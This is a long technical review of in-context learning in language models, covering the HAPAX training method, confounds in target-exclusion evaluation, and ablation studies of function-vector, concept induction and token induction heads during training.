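Target exclusion is meant to make the comparison fair by removing Vanilla's shortcut, but it also gives HAPAX a shortcut. This is an inference from the test's design and the published scores, and Şahin and colleagues did not test it.

HAPAX's training discourages the model from predicting tokens that followed an earlier separator, such as a colon. In a few-shot prompt, those tokens are the answers already shown. Under target exclusion, all of those answers are wrong for the new example, so the model is always right to avoid them.

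The sentiment task is the extreme case because it has only two labels, "positive" and "negative". If the right answer is "positive", target exclusion means that all five examples are labelled "negative". A model can then get a perfect score without using the review, by recognising the pair of labels and choosing the one missing from the examples. A model that always repeats the label in the examples will score zero.

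The sentiment results suggest that HAPAX avoids labels that already appear in its context. Under target exclusion, where no example has the correct label, the 2.8-billion-parameter HAPAX model scored 86.7% and Vanilla scored 20.6%, while guessing between the two labels would give 50%. Under standard evaluation, five examples from a balanced set include both labels about 94% of the time. A model that avoids both has no valid label left, and HAPAX scored only 28.8%.

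For tasks with more labels, we can work out how far elimination alone would get a model. Suppose that there are $K$ equally common labels, that the five examples show $D$ different wrong ones, and that the model picks at random from the labels it hasn't seen. Its expected accuracy is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{K-D}\right]$$

With five labels, for instance, the examples include three of the four wrong labels in 59% of cases, which leaves two possible answers. In another 23%, they include all four wrong labels, which leaves only the right answer.

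| Task, with target exclusion | Labels | Elimination alone | HAPAX, 1B | HAPAX, 2.8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 2 | 100% | 36.8% | 86.7% |
| News topic | 4 | 81% | 7.4% | 35.9% |
| Multiple-choice question | 5 | 59% | 10.0% | 44.3% |
| Musician to instrument | 4 | 81% | 3.5% | 5.3% |

A model could match or beat each of HAPAX's scores by elimination, without understanding the question, so the test doesn't show whether HAPAX can judge sentiment.

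Elimination works only if the model can tell what the other labels are. "Negative" suggests "positive" to almost any reader of English, but "guitar" hardly suggests three particular other instruments, which may be why HAPAX did so badly on musicians. *Unveiling In-Context Learning* (2024) looked inside models for signs that they had recognised a task from one example, such as the word "capital" after an example with Berlin. Its sentiment test relied on an association like the one between "negative" and "positive". The word "sentiment" didn't show up clearly, so the test looked for "positive" after an example labelled "negative".

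Thresholded-HAPAX scored 0.0% on sentiment even under target exclusion. If the vectors for "positive" and "negative" are similar enough to count as near-matches, the model's training would discourage both words once either has appeared. The same could apply to the letters that label the answers in the multiple-choice task, on which the model also scored 0.0%. This is only a guess for now, but comparing the vectors would test it.

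Şahin and colleagues report that the average gap between the two evaluations across training was 4.7 percentage points for Vanilla and 0.8 for HAPAX, and they conclude that copied labels affect HAPAX less. That is true of copying, but the earlier labels still affect HAPAX's answers. At the end of training, target exclusion more than doubled HAPAX's sentiment score and raised its score on athletes' sports from 28.6% to 42.8%. A model that ignored the earlier labels would score about the same in both evaluations.

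At 2.8 billion parameters, the three sentence-level tasks account for almost a third of HAPAX's 12-point lead under target exclusion. Some of its lead in the knowledge family probably has the same source. The overall scores of 30.3% and 18.4% therefore overstate HAPAX's advantage on abstractive tasks, perhaps by a lot.

A fairer sentiment test would show both labels equally often and compare only the probabilities the model gives to "positive" and "negative" at the end. Avoidance would lower both by about the same amount, so which one was higher would depend mostly on the review.

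### The cleaner evidence

The linguistic and translation tasks avoid most of this problem. They have so many possible answers that five random examples rarely include the right one, so Vanilla gains little from repeating labels, and target exclusion changes almost nothing. Elimination also helps little, because ruling out five of nearly 300 past-tense verbs barely improves a guess. In the one-billion-parameter models, HAPAX leads Vanilla 39.8% to 30.3% on the linguistic tasks and 6.1% to 4.3% on translation. It also leads on both types of task at 2.8 billion parameters.

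However, past tenses and plurals account for nearly all of the linguistic average, because both models score below 3% on antonyms and synonyms.

Even here, HAPAX's lead doesn't necessarily reflect better grammatical ability. Vanilla might sometimes answer "went" because "went" followed the separator earlier, which is the copying bias that Ali, Wolf and Titov found. HAPAX would avoid that mistake, and its higher score would show that copying interferes with grammatical ability in Vanilla, not that the ability is stronger in HAPAX. Counting Vanilla's wrong answers that repeat an earlier example would show how much this matters.

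HAPAX formed 78.2% of past tenses correctly, a score that neither repeating labels nor avoiding them could produce. So applying a familiar transformation to a new word evidently doesn't require the strong inductive copying that ordinary training produces. The evidence that HAPAX can do such tasks is stronger than the evidence that it does them better than Vanilla.

Many of the other scores are too low to support much of a conclusion about either model. Vanilla scored below 10% on 15 of the 34 tasks. In translation, it averaged 4.3%, or about 42 of the 981 words per language, compared with about 60 for HAPAX. The marking also seems strict. The example prompt translates French "argile" as "mud", so a model that answered "clay" would presumably be marked wrong.

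The results by task come from one training run per model and one random selection of examples. Şahin and colleagues saw similar overall trends in two more pairs of one-billion-parameter models, but differences on single tasks may well vary more from run to run. For example, vanilla scored 71.1% on putting a word's first letter in lower case with one billion parameters, but only 55.0% with 2.8 billion. The larger model probably isn't really worse at this, so a 15-point difference on any single task is weak evidence.

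All the tasks are also short. The answer is usually a word, a letter or a number, and the five examples make the format obvious. The tests don't cover other abilities that require context, such as following an argument through a long document or combining several instructions.

### Do the examples teach the task or only identify it?

A model asked to name Egypt's capital needs the examples in its prompt only to identify the task, because the answer comes from its weights. Researchers have tried to distinguish this use of examples from cases where the model learns a new task from them.

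*What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context* (2023) distinguishes task recognition from task learning. In task recognition, the model identifies the task from the kinds of inputs and labels in the prompt, without using how they are paired, and then answers from what it learned in training. For example, film reviews with the labels "positive" and "negative" are enough to suggest sentiment classification, even if the labels are attached to the wrong reviews. In task learning, the model learns a new mapping from inputs to labels using the pairs in the prompt.

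To test task learning separately, the study replaces the labels with symbols with no obvious meaning and removes all description of the task. It assigns the symbols at random for each prompt, so one symbol might stand for "positive" in one prompt and "negative" in the next. The model can't work out the assignment from stored knowledge, so it has to use the pairs in the prompt. According to the summary in *Beyond Prediction* (2026), models could recognise a task even without correct labels, and could separately learn mappings that their training had not supplied.

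The distinction may matter for models like HAPAX because Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, found that the two abilities compete during training. They also found that stronger competition goes with worse few-shot performance. A change in the training loss could therefore strengthen one ability and weaken the other while the average few-shot score stays about the same.

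Şahin and colleagues compared prompts with one example and with five. Accuracy was higher with five on most tasks for all three models, and they conclude that the models benefit from the examples and don't rely only on knowledge they would use without any. This seems right, but the result doesn't show whether the models learn the task or only recognise it. A model that only recognises tasks would also improve, because more examples make the task clearer. "Greece: Athens" could introduce a list of capitals, large cities or tourist destinations, and four more pairs make capitals more likely.

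Most of the 34 tasks need only recognition, meaning that the examples mainly indicate which of its existing abilities the model should use. In the knowledge and translation families, the examples don't contain the required fact, so the model has to get it from its weights. *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025) describes an experiment that supports this. Researchers can take a model's internal representation of a task from a prompt with examples and insert it while the model processes a prompt without any, and the model then performs the task.

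Two tasks come closer to testing whether the models use the pairing of inputs and answers. "Next item" asks for the item that follows a given weekday, month, letter or number, and "previous item" reverses the same pairs. Both tasks have the same kinds of inputs and answers, so only the pairing shows which direction is correct. HAPAX scored 26.7% on next items and 4.4% on previous items. Vanilla scored 12.4% and 3.1%, and the larger models show the same pattern. A model that recognised a familiar series and always continued it forwards would produce scores like these. Going backwards may also be harder, since people seldom list the days of the week in reverse, but there's no sign here that either model learned the direction from the examples.

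de Wynter (2026), in *Is In-Context Learning Learning?*, argues that in-context learning does count as learning mathematically, even though models rely on prior knowledge and the examples they are given, but that only experiments can show what kind of learning it is. For HAPAX, the usual experiment with arbitrary symbols wouldn't be fair. The right symbol has to appear in the examples, or the model couldn't know it, so the correct answer is always a label that HAPAX has learned to avoid.

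A better test would use an unfamiliar rule whose answers rarely repeat, such as adding 17 to each number. The pairs would carry information that the model couldn't get from the inputs and answers separately, and repeating or avoiding earlier answers wouldn't help. If HAPAX did as well as Vanilla on such tasks, that would be evidence that the ability to learn a new mapping from examples, and not only to recognise an old one, can develop without much inductive copying.

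## Which parts of the model do the non-copying work?

A model that can hardly copy but still completes "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt" with "Cairo" must have another way to infer that the task is naming capitals. This seems to involve function-vector heads, which carry a representation of the task shown in the examples, and concept induction heads, which copy the meaning of a whole word rather than its individual tokens. Researchers disagree about how much few-shot learning depends on these attention heads and how much on ordinary induction heads.

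### How researchers find function-vector heads

Eric Todd and colleagues introduced function-vector heads in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, starting from an observation about antonyms. They averaged the residual stream of GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters, at the last token of many prompts that paired words with their opposites. When they gave the model a new word without any examples and added this average at layer 12, it produced the opposite 24.3% of the time. The stream must therefore have contained information about the task and not just about the words in each prompt.

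To find out which heads supply this information, they compared correct prompts with scrambled ones. For antonyms, the procedure works like this:

1. Run the model on correct prompts such as "hot: cold, tall: short, early:", where the answer is "late". Record each head's output at the final colon and average it over many such prompts.
2. Run the model on a prompt with shuffled answers, such as "hot: short, tall: cold, early:". The examples no longer show a consistent relation, so the model usually gives "late" a lower probability.
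3. Run the shuffled prompt again, but replace one head's output at the final colon with its average from the correct prompts.
4. Measure how much the probability of "late" rises.

The effect of head $h$ on one prompt is therefore

$$\text{effect}(h) = p(y \mid \tilde{P},\; h := \bar{a}_h) - p(y \mid \tilde{P})$$

where $\tilde{P}$ is the shuffled prompt, $y$ is the right answer and $\bar{a}_h$ is the head's average output on correct prompts. If replacing the output raises the probability of "late" from 0.20 to 0.26, the effect is 0.06. A head's function-vector score is its average effect over many prompts and tasks.

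Because $\bar{a}_h$ is an average over antonym prompts with different words, it can restore only what those prompts have in common, which doesn't identify "late" as the answer.

Todd and colleagues selected the ten highest-scoring heads of GPT-J's 448, most of them in the early-middle layers. These heads attend mainly to the answers in the examples when the model reaches the end of a prompt. An induction head would attend to the same places, since the current token is a colon and each answer follows an earlier colon. But not all ten heads show the induction pattern on other text with repeated tokens.

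The method probably misses some heads that help identify the task. A shuffled antonym prompt still consists of adjectives and their opposites in the wrong order, which may be enough to suggest antonyms. GPT-J still answered 39.1% of shuffled prompts correctly, averaged over six tasks. A head that recognises the task from the kinds of words alone would have much the same output on shuffled and unshuffled prompts, so swapping one output for the other would change little. The score therefore favours heads that depend on how the inputs and answers are paired.

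### Adding a task to an unrelated prompt

The function vector for a task $t$ is the sum of the selected heads' average outputs on correct prompts:

$$v_t = \sum_{h \in \mathcal{A}} \bar{a}_h^{\,t}$$

where $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of selected heads. Todd and colleagues added the antonym vector to GPT-J's residual stream at the end of sentences that looked nothing like the original prompts, and at each token the model then generated. They counted a completion as correct if the opposite of the given word appeared within five tokens.

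| Text, with a word in place of x | Opposite given, without the vector | Opposite given, with the vector |
|---|---|---|
| The word "x", means | 1.5% | 55.2% |
| When I think of x, I usually | 0.0% | 61.1% |
| The word x can be understood as a synonym for | 2.4% | 52.7% |

With the vector, the model gives an antonym more than half the time, even when the sentence is the last one, which asks for a synonym. None of the sentences contains an example or the answer, so inductive copying can't explain the result. The percentages count only words that GPT-J had already answered correctly when shown ten examples, so they measure how much of an existing ability the vector can trigger.

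Other tasks gave similar results. Across six tasks, including capitals and past tenses, adding the right vector to a prompt without examples raised GPT-J's accuracy from 5.5% to 57.5%. In Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, accuracy rose from 8.2% to 83.8%. Adding an average of GPT-J's whole residual stream raised its accuracy only to 9.5%, so the choice of heads that contribute to the vector matters a great deal.

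Function-vector heads seem to do only part of the non-copying work. They carry the information about which task to do, and later components produce the answer. A function vector's effect drops sharply when researchers add it in the late layers, which suggests that the layers after it have to do further computation. The vector often favours words from the set of possible answers, but Todd and colleagues found that this information alone was not enough to reconstruct the vector. The search for function-vector heads tests only attention heads, so it doesn't identify the later components.

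The method may not work equally well in every model family. *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* reports similar results for Alibaba's Qwen3 models, but adding a function vector had not yet made Google's Gemma3 models perform a task without examples.

### Removing function-vector heads and induction heads

Adding a vector can show that the vector can trigger a task, but not that the model normally relies on the heads that supply it. Yin and Steinhardt therefore removed heads and measured what the model could no longer do. They tested 12 models: seven Pythia models, four sizes of GPT-2 and the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. The smallest had 70 million parameters.

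They ranked the heads in each model by function-vector score and again by prefix-matching score, then removed between 1% and 20% of all heads from the top of each ranking. To remove a head, they replaced its output with its average over the task prompts. They also removed randomly chosen heads for comparison.

Yin and Steinhardt measured few-shot accuracy on 19 tasks, 11 from the collection by Todd and colleagues and eight new, with 100 prompts per task and ten examples per prompt. They calculated the function-vector scores on 26 other tasks, so they didn't choose the heads using the test tasks.

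Removing function-vector heads reduced accuracy more than removing induction heads did, especially in larger models. But removing induction heads still reduced accuracy more than removing random heads, and the difference between removing function-vector heads and removing induction heads shrank as more heads were removed.

The similarity may come from overlap between the rankings. In most models, the top function-vector heads ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile for prefix matching, so removing the top 10% of heads by prefix matching also removes many function-vector heads. But in seven of the 12 models, no head was in the top 2% of both rankings, and in the others only 5–15% of the top induction heads were also top function-vector heads.

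To separate the two groups, Yin and Steinhardt repeated the experiment but spared the top 2% of function-vector heads when they removed induction heads, and vice versa. In the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, which has 1,024 heads, 2% is about 20.

| Heads removed | Effect on few-shot accuracy | Effect on token-loss difference |
|---|---|---|
| Function-vector heads, sparing top induction heads | Large drop, with a wider gap over induction heads in larger models | Smaller than for induction heads in models above 345 million parameters |
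| Induction heads, sparing top function-vector heads | About the same as removing random heads in models above 1 billion parameters | Larger than for function-vector heads above 345 million parameters, but the gap narrows with size |

In the smallest model, both kinds of head had similar effects on few-shot accuracy. This model has only 48 heads, so 2% of them is a single head and the comparison is crude.

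The results are good evidence that larger models can do these tasks without most of their induction heads, as long as the top function-vector heads remain. They are weaker evidence that induction contributes nothing. When Yin and Steinhardt remove induction heads with exclusions, they keep heads that score high on both the induction and function-vector measures, so the experiment can't detect any contribution those heads make by matching repeated patterns.

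The function-vector score selects heads that raise the probability of the right answer in few-shot prompts, whereas the prefix-matching score selects heads by where they attend in random text. The function-vector score should therefore be better at finding heads that matter for few-shot accuracy, even when scoring and testing use separate tasks. It would be fairer to rank induction heads by how much they contribute to copying.

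### Why accuracy and loss point to different heads

Yin and Steinhardt calculated the token-loss difference on 10,000 texts from the Pile. This difference probably depends more on induction heads because so much of it comes from copyable tokens, which those heads help to predict.

Function-vector heads should matter most where earlier text establishes a task, for example by listing words with their opposites. Ordinary text rarely does this, but in a few-shot test every scored answer depends on recognising the task.

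Olsson and colleagues found that the token-loss difference can rise when a model gets worse, so a small change in it doesn't show that the removed heads were unimportant.

Accuracy has a different weakness, because it changes only when the model's answer changes. If the probability of "Cairo" falls from 0.9 to 0.6, the model still answers "Cairo" and accuracy stays the same. The few-shot results would be easier to compare with the loss results if researchers also reported the loss on the answers.

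### Concept induction heads

Token-by-token induction is poorly suited to translation. The French "pommes de terre" and the English "potatoes" have different numbers of tokens, so a model can't match them one token at a time. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) looked for heads that copy a whole word at once. The four models they studied, Llama 2, Llama 3, OLMo 2 and Pythia, each have about seven or eight billion parameters.

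They reasoned that a head that copies a whole word should help to predict the word's later tokens in advance. "Waxwing", for example, might consist of the tokens "w", "ax" and "wing". The test works as follows:

1. Build a prompt from random tokens followed by "waxwing", then repeat the random tokens and add "w". The next token should be "ax".
2. Make a corrupted version by replacing everything in the first half with other random tokens, so that "waxwing" no longer appears there.
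3. Take one head's output from the original prompt at the position just before the final "w", and insert it at the same position in the corrupted prompt.
4. Measure how much the probability of "ax" rises at the next position.

Written as a formula, a head's concept-copying score is

$$\text{ConceptCopying}(h) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{C}|}\sum_{c\in\mathcal{C}}\left[p(c_2 \mid \text{corrupted},\, h\ \text{restored}) - p(c_2 \mid \text{corrupted})\right]$$

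where $c_2$ is the second token of word or name $c$, and $\mathcal{C}$ is a set of 1,024 names and other terms. At the position where the researchers insert the head's output, the next token is "w", not "ax". A head that copies only the next token would help with "w", but it shouldn't help much with "ax".

Feucht and colleagues also tested whether the heads carry the next few tokens as an arbitrary list. They replaced the words with random tokens and again measured the effect on the second token. Some heads raised its probability, but the largest effects were at least three times smaller than for real words and names. This suggests that the heads copy meaningful units.

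For comparison, the researchers scored every head on how much it helped predict the first of several random tokens. This token-copying score identifies ordinary induction heads by their effect on copying, which avoids one of the problems with ranking them by attention. The two scores were not correlated, and few heads ranked near the top on both.

Concept induction heads also attend to different tokens than ordinary induction heads do. When the next word to copy is "windowpane", split into "window", "p" and "ane", an ordinary induction head attends to "window". A concept induction head attends to "ane", because models tend to store the meaning of a whole word at its last token. The prefix-matching score only counts attention to the next token to copy, so a search that uses it can miss concept induction heads.

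### Translation and paraphrase

To see what each kind of head contributes, Feucht and colleagues gave the models a list of ten foreign words followed by their English translations in the same order. The models had to continue the English list. Other versions of the task used synonyms, antonyms, capitalised words, and exact copies of English words or random tokens. The researchers then removed more and more heads, starting from the top of each ranking.

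In Llama 2, the results were:

| Task | Concept induction heads removed | Token-level induction heads removed |
|---|---|---|
| Translate words | Accuracy falls | Little effect |
| Give synonyms or antonyms | Accuracy falls | Little effect |
| Copy English words | Little effect | Little effect |
| Copy random tokens | Little effect | Model fails |

A model can apparently copy an English word either by its tokens or by its meaning, so losing one kind of head does little harm. Copying random tokens depends on the heads that copy tokens, because random tokens have no shared meaning. Translation depends on the heads that copy meaning, because the translated word has different tokens.

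Llama 3 and OLMo 2 behaved similarly, but the effect of removing token-level heads was less clear in Pythia. The separation was also weaker when every word was a single token, so token-level heads may help with meaning in those cases.

Translation by concept induction still involves a form of copying. The model has to find the right foreign word in the earlier list and copy its meaning, although the English tokens need not have appeared anywhere. This account is close to Olsson and colleagues' description of fuzzy copying, but is more specific about what the head copies. For antonyms, the model has to reverse the meaning as well as copy it. Concept induction heads may plausibly supply the word while function-vector heads supply the relation, though the results for the lists don't test this directly.

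Feucht and colleagues removed 32 of the token-level heads from Llama 2 and asked it to repeat a sentence. The model kept most of the meaning but changed the wording. For example, it left out "not without pleasure" and replaced "in many cases" with "many times". Llama 3, also with some token-level heads removed, rewrote a short Python loop as a list comprehension, a more compact way to build the same list.

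Feucht and colleagues compare this to deep dyslexia, a reading disorder in which a person may read "canary" aloud as "parrot". The model's paraphrases suggest that it can still retrieve a sentence's meaning when it can't reliably retrieve the exact tokens. The accuracy scores on the word lists are stronger evidence than these paraphrases, which are individual examples. The researchers also chose 32 heads because this number produced paraphrases while leaving the model some ability to copy.

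### The case for induction heads

Crosbie and Shutova found a much larger role for induction heads in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024). They ranked the heads of two open models, Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B, by prefix-matching score and removed the top 1% or 3%.

Removing the heads lowered performance on abstract pattern recognition tasks by up to about 32%, to nearly random guessing. On language tasks, it brought few-shot performance close to what the models achieved without any examples.

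This disagreement with Yin and Steinhardt can't come from using the token-loss difference, because both studies measured few-shot performance. Model size doesn't seem to explain it either. Yin and Steinhardt found that induction heads mattered less in larger models, but Crosbie and Shutova found large effects in models bigger than any that Yin and Steinhardt tested.

The choice of tasks probably explains part of it. Crosbie and Shutova also tested language tasks with labels unrelated in meaning to the categories they stood for. A model has to retrieve the right label from the examples, and an induction-like head would be useful for that. Recognising an abstract pattern may likewise depend on finding repeated elements in the prompt. Most of Todd and colleagues' few-shot tasks rely more on abilities the model already has, such as forming a plural.

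Feucht and colleagues provide better evidence that the choice of task matters, because they used Llama-3-8B too. Removing token-level induction heads from that model badly damaged its copying of random tokens but harmed translation and other tasks based on meaning much less. How important this kind of head appears can therefore depend on the task, even within a single model. However, Feucht and colleagues ranked heads by their effect on copying, not by prefix matching, so the two studies may have removed different heads.

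Differences between tasks can't explain everything, though. Yin and Steinhardt also found that removing induction heads did more harm than removing random heads, but not when they spared the top function-vector heads. They argue that earlier studies, including Crosbie and Shutova's, may have attributed the effects of function-vector heads to induction. This could explain the drop on language tasks with ordinary labels, but it's less convincing for tasks where the answer has to come from the prompt. Repeating the 1% and 3% ablations on both sets of tasks while sparing the top function-vector heads would show how much each explanation contributes.

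Crosbie and Shutova tried to isolate the induction mechanism with a method called attention knockout. They blocked each token from attending to any token that came directly after one similar to itself, rather than removing a whole head. In the "Mrs Petrov" example, this would stop the second "Mrs" from attending to "Petrov" but not to the other words.

This is more precise than removing the head, but it doesn't fully answer the objection about overlap. In a few-shot prompt, the tokens that follow earlier separators are the example answers, and function-vector heads attend to these same tokens. If a head both copies and carries task information, knockout would interfere with both. Lower accuracy would show that the head needs to attend to the example answers, but not whether it copies one of them or uses them to identify the task.

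### The heads that form without reward for copying

Şahin and colleagues looked for function-vector heads and concept induction heads in HAPAX, the model trained without loss on positions that induction can predict. Function-vector heads still formed, which shows that they don't require the usual training signal for copying. This is informative because, in some ordinary models, heads that became function-vector heads had earlier behaved like induction heads. Removing the function-vector heads from HAPAX reduced accuracy on abstractive tasks more than removing the heads with the highest prefix-matching scores did, which agrees with what Yin and Steinhardt found in ordinary models.

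Concept induction heads formed too. When the researchers sorted the heads by concept-copying score, the pattern was similar in Vanilla and HAPAX. These heads may form in HAPAX because some of what they do could still be rewarded. Although HAPAX gets no reward for predicting "ax" when "waxwing" appears a second time with the same tokens, it can get one for predicting the initial "w" if a different token comes before it this time. It can also benefit from recalling a word's meaning when the next word is a translation or an inflected form with different tokens. Şahin and colleagues did not test this explanation.

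The researchers describe both kinds of head as causally important in HAPAX. The evidence is stronger for function-vector heads, because they removed those heads and measured accuracy on abstractive tasks. A concept-copying score also comes from an intervention, but it measures how much a head helps the model repeat a word, not whether the model needs the head to translate one.

Removing the top two previous-token heads brought Vanilla's accuracy to nearly zero. HAPAX lost less accuracy, and Thresholded-HAPAX, whose training also gave no reward for near-matches, lost less still. Şahin and colleagues conclude that Vanilla's strategies depend heavily on these heads, while HAPAX training produced more distributed strategies.

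Previous-token heads are the first half of the induction circuit, but function-vector heads may use the same information, so Vanilla's collapse does not necessarily show that abstractive tasks need induction. A function-vector head could find the answers in the examples by attending to tokens that come directly after a colon, and it would need a previous-token head to record which tokens those are. Removing previous-token heads might then stop the model from identifying the task, even if no head copies an answer.

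Models also use previous-token heads to combine the pieces of a split word into a single representation, so a model with these heads ablated might not process the question properly. Measuring the loss on words that appear for the first time would help show whether the ablation had damaged only its use of examples or its language processing in general.

HAPAX's smaller drop also has more than one possible explanation. If HAPAX has several previous-token heads of similar strength, removing the top two would leave most of the previous-token information intact. HAPAX might then use the same strategy as Vanilla, but spread over more heads. A fairer comparison would remove previous-token heads until each model had lost the same amount of previous-token information.

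Another experiment suggests why some prefix matching remains in HAPAX. Şahin and colleagues took the output of layer 4 from Vanilla after 5,000 training steps, which included information from a strong previous-token head, and inserted it into the same model with its original random weights. The highest prefix-matching score among the later, untrained heads rose from 0.076 to 0.122. Scores also rose for two of the three heads that scored highest in HAPAX at the end of training. HAPAX and Vanilla started from the same random weights, so some heads may have had a slight tendency towards prefix matching before training. But the increase was too small to account by itself for the much higher score of HAPAX's strongest head.

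## Do the other abilities grow out of copying during training?

Function-vector heads form in HAPAX even though its training gives no reward for copying. In ordinary models, however, some of the heads that ended up carrying function vectors had looked like induction heads earlier on. So copying might be a stage that models normally pass through on the way to other uses of context. This idea combines three claims that need different evidence:

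- Order: models learn to copy before they learn to use worked examples in other ways.
- Reuse: some heads that match repeated text early in training do other work later.
- Necessity: the other abilities can't develop unless copying develops first.

Order and reuse could both hold even if a model could learn the other abilities just as well without copying.

### Which ability appears first?

Şahin and colleagues tracked Vanilla's performance on several tasks during training. Its ability to copy random sequences improved first, at the same point as the sharp fall in loss.

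The attention heads appear in a similar order. Yin and Steinhardt examined eight training snapshots of each of seven Pythia models. Induction heads appeared at about step 1,000 of 143,000 (2 billion tokens), and function-vector heads at about step 16,000 (34 billion tokens). Prefix-matching scores rose sharply and then levelled off or fell slightly, while function-vector scores climbed slowly until the end of training.

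Few-shot accuracy began to rise at about the time the induction heads appeared, long before the function-vector scores began to rise. Yin and Steinhardt think induction heads may cause the first improvement and function-vector heads the later ones. But function-vector heads might start to help before their scores stand out, and eight snapshots are too few to date either change precisely.

It is hard to say when copying emerges during training, because the answer depends on the test. In *Language Models "Grok" to Copy*, Lv, Xie and colleagues (2024) trained models with 162 million parameters on 40 billion tokens. Each test prompt contained 50 different random sequences, averaging about 18 tokens each, followed by the first 12 tokens of one of them. The model had to supply the next six tokens of that sequence.

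The training loss settled after about 5 billion tokens, but copying accuracy was still low at 10 billion and jumped at 15 billion. The token-loss difference had stopped changing earlier, after about 1.85 billion. Lv and colleagues compare the late jump to grokking, in which a network suddenly starts doing well on new examples long after it has fitted its training data.

This seems to contradict the early rise in Vanilla, but the smaller models' test was much harder. Vanilla only had to give the last token of a 25-token sequence that it had just seen. The smaller models had to find the right one of 50 sequences, up to about 900 tokens back, and then get six tokens right. Scoring all six together also makes a gradual improvement look more sudden. If a model gets each token right 80% of the time, independently of the others, it gets all six right only 26% of the time. At 95% per token, that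 rises to 74%.

Lv and colleagues also found that models trained with different batch sizes learned to copy after about 38,000 weight updates, even though they had processed different numbers of tokens by then. Token counts are therefore a poor measure of training progress when comparing studies that used different training settings.

The claim about order holds for short-range copying in ordinary models. It may not hold for reliable long-range copying, which could still be developing when few-shot accuracy starts to rise. Lv and colleagues couldn't check this because their models were too small to do few-shot tasks well.

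### Why coming first doesn't mean helping

Induction itself has precursors. In *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*, Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers on sequences from Markov chains, in which the probability of each symbol depends only on the symbol before it. Each sequence came from a different chain, so the model had to estimate the probabilities from the sequence itself.

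There are two simple ways to do this. A model can count how often each symbol has occurred, or it can count what has followed the current symbol:

$$\hat p_{\text{single}}(b) = \frac{n(b)}{t} \qquad\qquad \hat p_{\text{pair}}(b \mid a) = \frac{n(ab)}{\sum_c n(ac)}$$

Here $a$ is the current symbol, $t$ is the length of the sequence so far, $n(b)$ is the number of times $b$ has occurred and $n(ab)$ is the number of times $b$ has directly followed $a$. In the sequence A B A B B A B A, half the symbols are B, so the single-symbol count gives B a probability of one half. But B followed all three earlier As, so the pair count makes B almost certain.

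The models at first gave every symbol the same probability, then used single-symbol counts, and then changed rapidly to pair counts. Edelman and colleagues call the heads that count pairs "statistical induction heads" because they work like induction heads but take all the earlier matches into account.

Models learn to count single symbols before they learn to count pairs, but Edelman and colleagues found evidence that the first ability may delay the second rather than prepare the model for it. The simpler method already predicts fairly well, so the model may have less to gain from a better one. Copying could likewise delay the abilities that appear after it.

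Models can also learn in stages on tasks that exact copying cannot solve. In *Beyond Induction Heads*, Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025) studied a meta-learning task, in which a model has to infer a small new task from its context, and found that circuits emerged in several phases.

### Heads that change roles

The evidence for reuse comes from tracking individual heads during training. Yin and Steinhardt found that many heads with high function-vector scores at the end of training had early prefix-matching scores about as high as those of heads that remained induction heads. These heads' prefix-matching scores then fell as their function-vector scores rose. One head in layer 8 of the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model is a clear example.

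Yin and Steinhardt never saw the opposite change, from a function-vector head to an induction head, and they take this as support for the idea that induction leads to function vectors. But timing alone could explain most of this result, because induction heads form long before any head has a high function-vector score, which leaves little opportunity for the reverse.

They offer two conjectures about what the change means. One is that an induction head is an early version of a function-vector head, and training replaces its simple mechanism with a better one. This doesn't explain the function-vector heads whose prefix-matching scores were low throughout training. The other is that a function-vector head combines induction with something else, so its prefix-matching score falls as its attention has to serve several purposes. If so, function-vector heads that do little induction should matter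 less, but removing those heads still greatly reduces few-shot accuracy.

In few-shot prompts, both kinds of head attend to the example answers, so a head could keep choosing positions in much the same way and change only how it uses the information there. Prefix-matching scores don't show whether these heads ever copied much.

A much smaller model shows how such a change can happen. In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) trained transformers with two attention layers and no MLPs to label images of handwritten characters. Each sequence had two labeled images, followed by a third to label. The third image always showed the same character as one of the first two, and each character kept its label throughout training, so the model could get the label from either the context or its weights.

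To test whether the model followed the context or relied on its weights, the researchers swapped the two labels in the context. Suppose character X had label 24 throughout training and character Y had label 25, but the context now pairs X with 25 and Y with 24. When shown another X, a model that follows the context answers 25, and a model that relies on its weights answers 24.

Early in training, the model used an ordinary induction circuit to answer from the context. Later it answered with the stored label, but it still relied on the context. It hardly did better than chance when the right label was absent from the context. It had learned to find the stored label among those in the context and copy it, regardless of its position.

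The second-layer heads did the copying in both strategies and changed very little between them, while the first-layer heads switched from attending to the previous token to attending to their own position. Singh and colleagues confirmed this by combining layers from different points in training. The model still went through the same change of strategy when they gave every earlier snapshot the second layer from the end of training, but its behaviour stayed the same when they kept the first layer from one snapshot and let the second layer develop.

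In the larger models, a head's prefix-matching score can therefore fall without much change in the head itself. If an earlier layer stops supplying the record of the previous token, the head has nothing to match. Some of the heads that Yin and Steinhardt followed may have changed less than their scores suggest.

In the small model, too, the strategy based on stored labels came after the induction strategy and took over its heads, but didn't require it. A model with a single layer, which can't form the usual induction circuit, could also learn the stored-label strategy. Instead, the stored-label strategy seems to have helped the induction strategy develop. Singh and colleagues found that the induction strategy could not emerge quickly by itself and needed the slow development of the strategy that later replaced it. They call this mixture of cooperation and competition "coopetition".

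Which strategy the model ends up using depends on the data. Normally, the repeated character appeared as two different drawings. When the researchers used the same image in both places, the model kept using the induction strategy instead of drifting towards stored labels.

Both strategies end by copying a label from the context, so this isn't an example of an abstractive ability growing out of copying. It does make reuse more plausible, because it shows that gradient training can give an existing head a new role by changing only the head's input. In language models, the evidence for reuse still comes from tracking the scores of individual heads during training. These scores are good evidence that some heads change roles, but not that those heads had to start as induction heads.

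### Does extra practice at copying help?

If copying is a useful step towards other abilities, training a model on more copying might help it learn them better. Sabry and Belz (2025), in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, tested this by adding short copying exercises to the training text. In the first version, each exercise was 20 random tokens, a space and the same 20 tokens again. A second version repeated the tokens in reverse order, and a third mixed the two.

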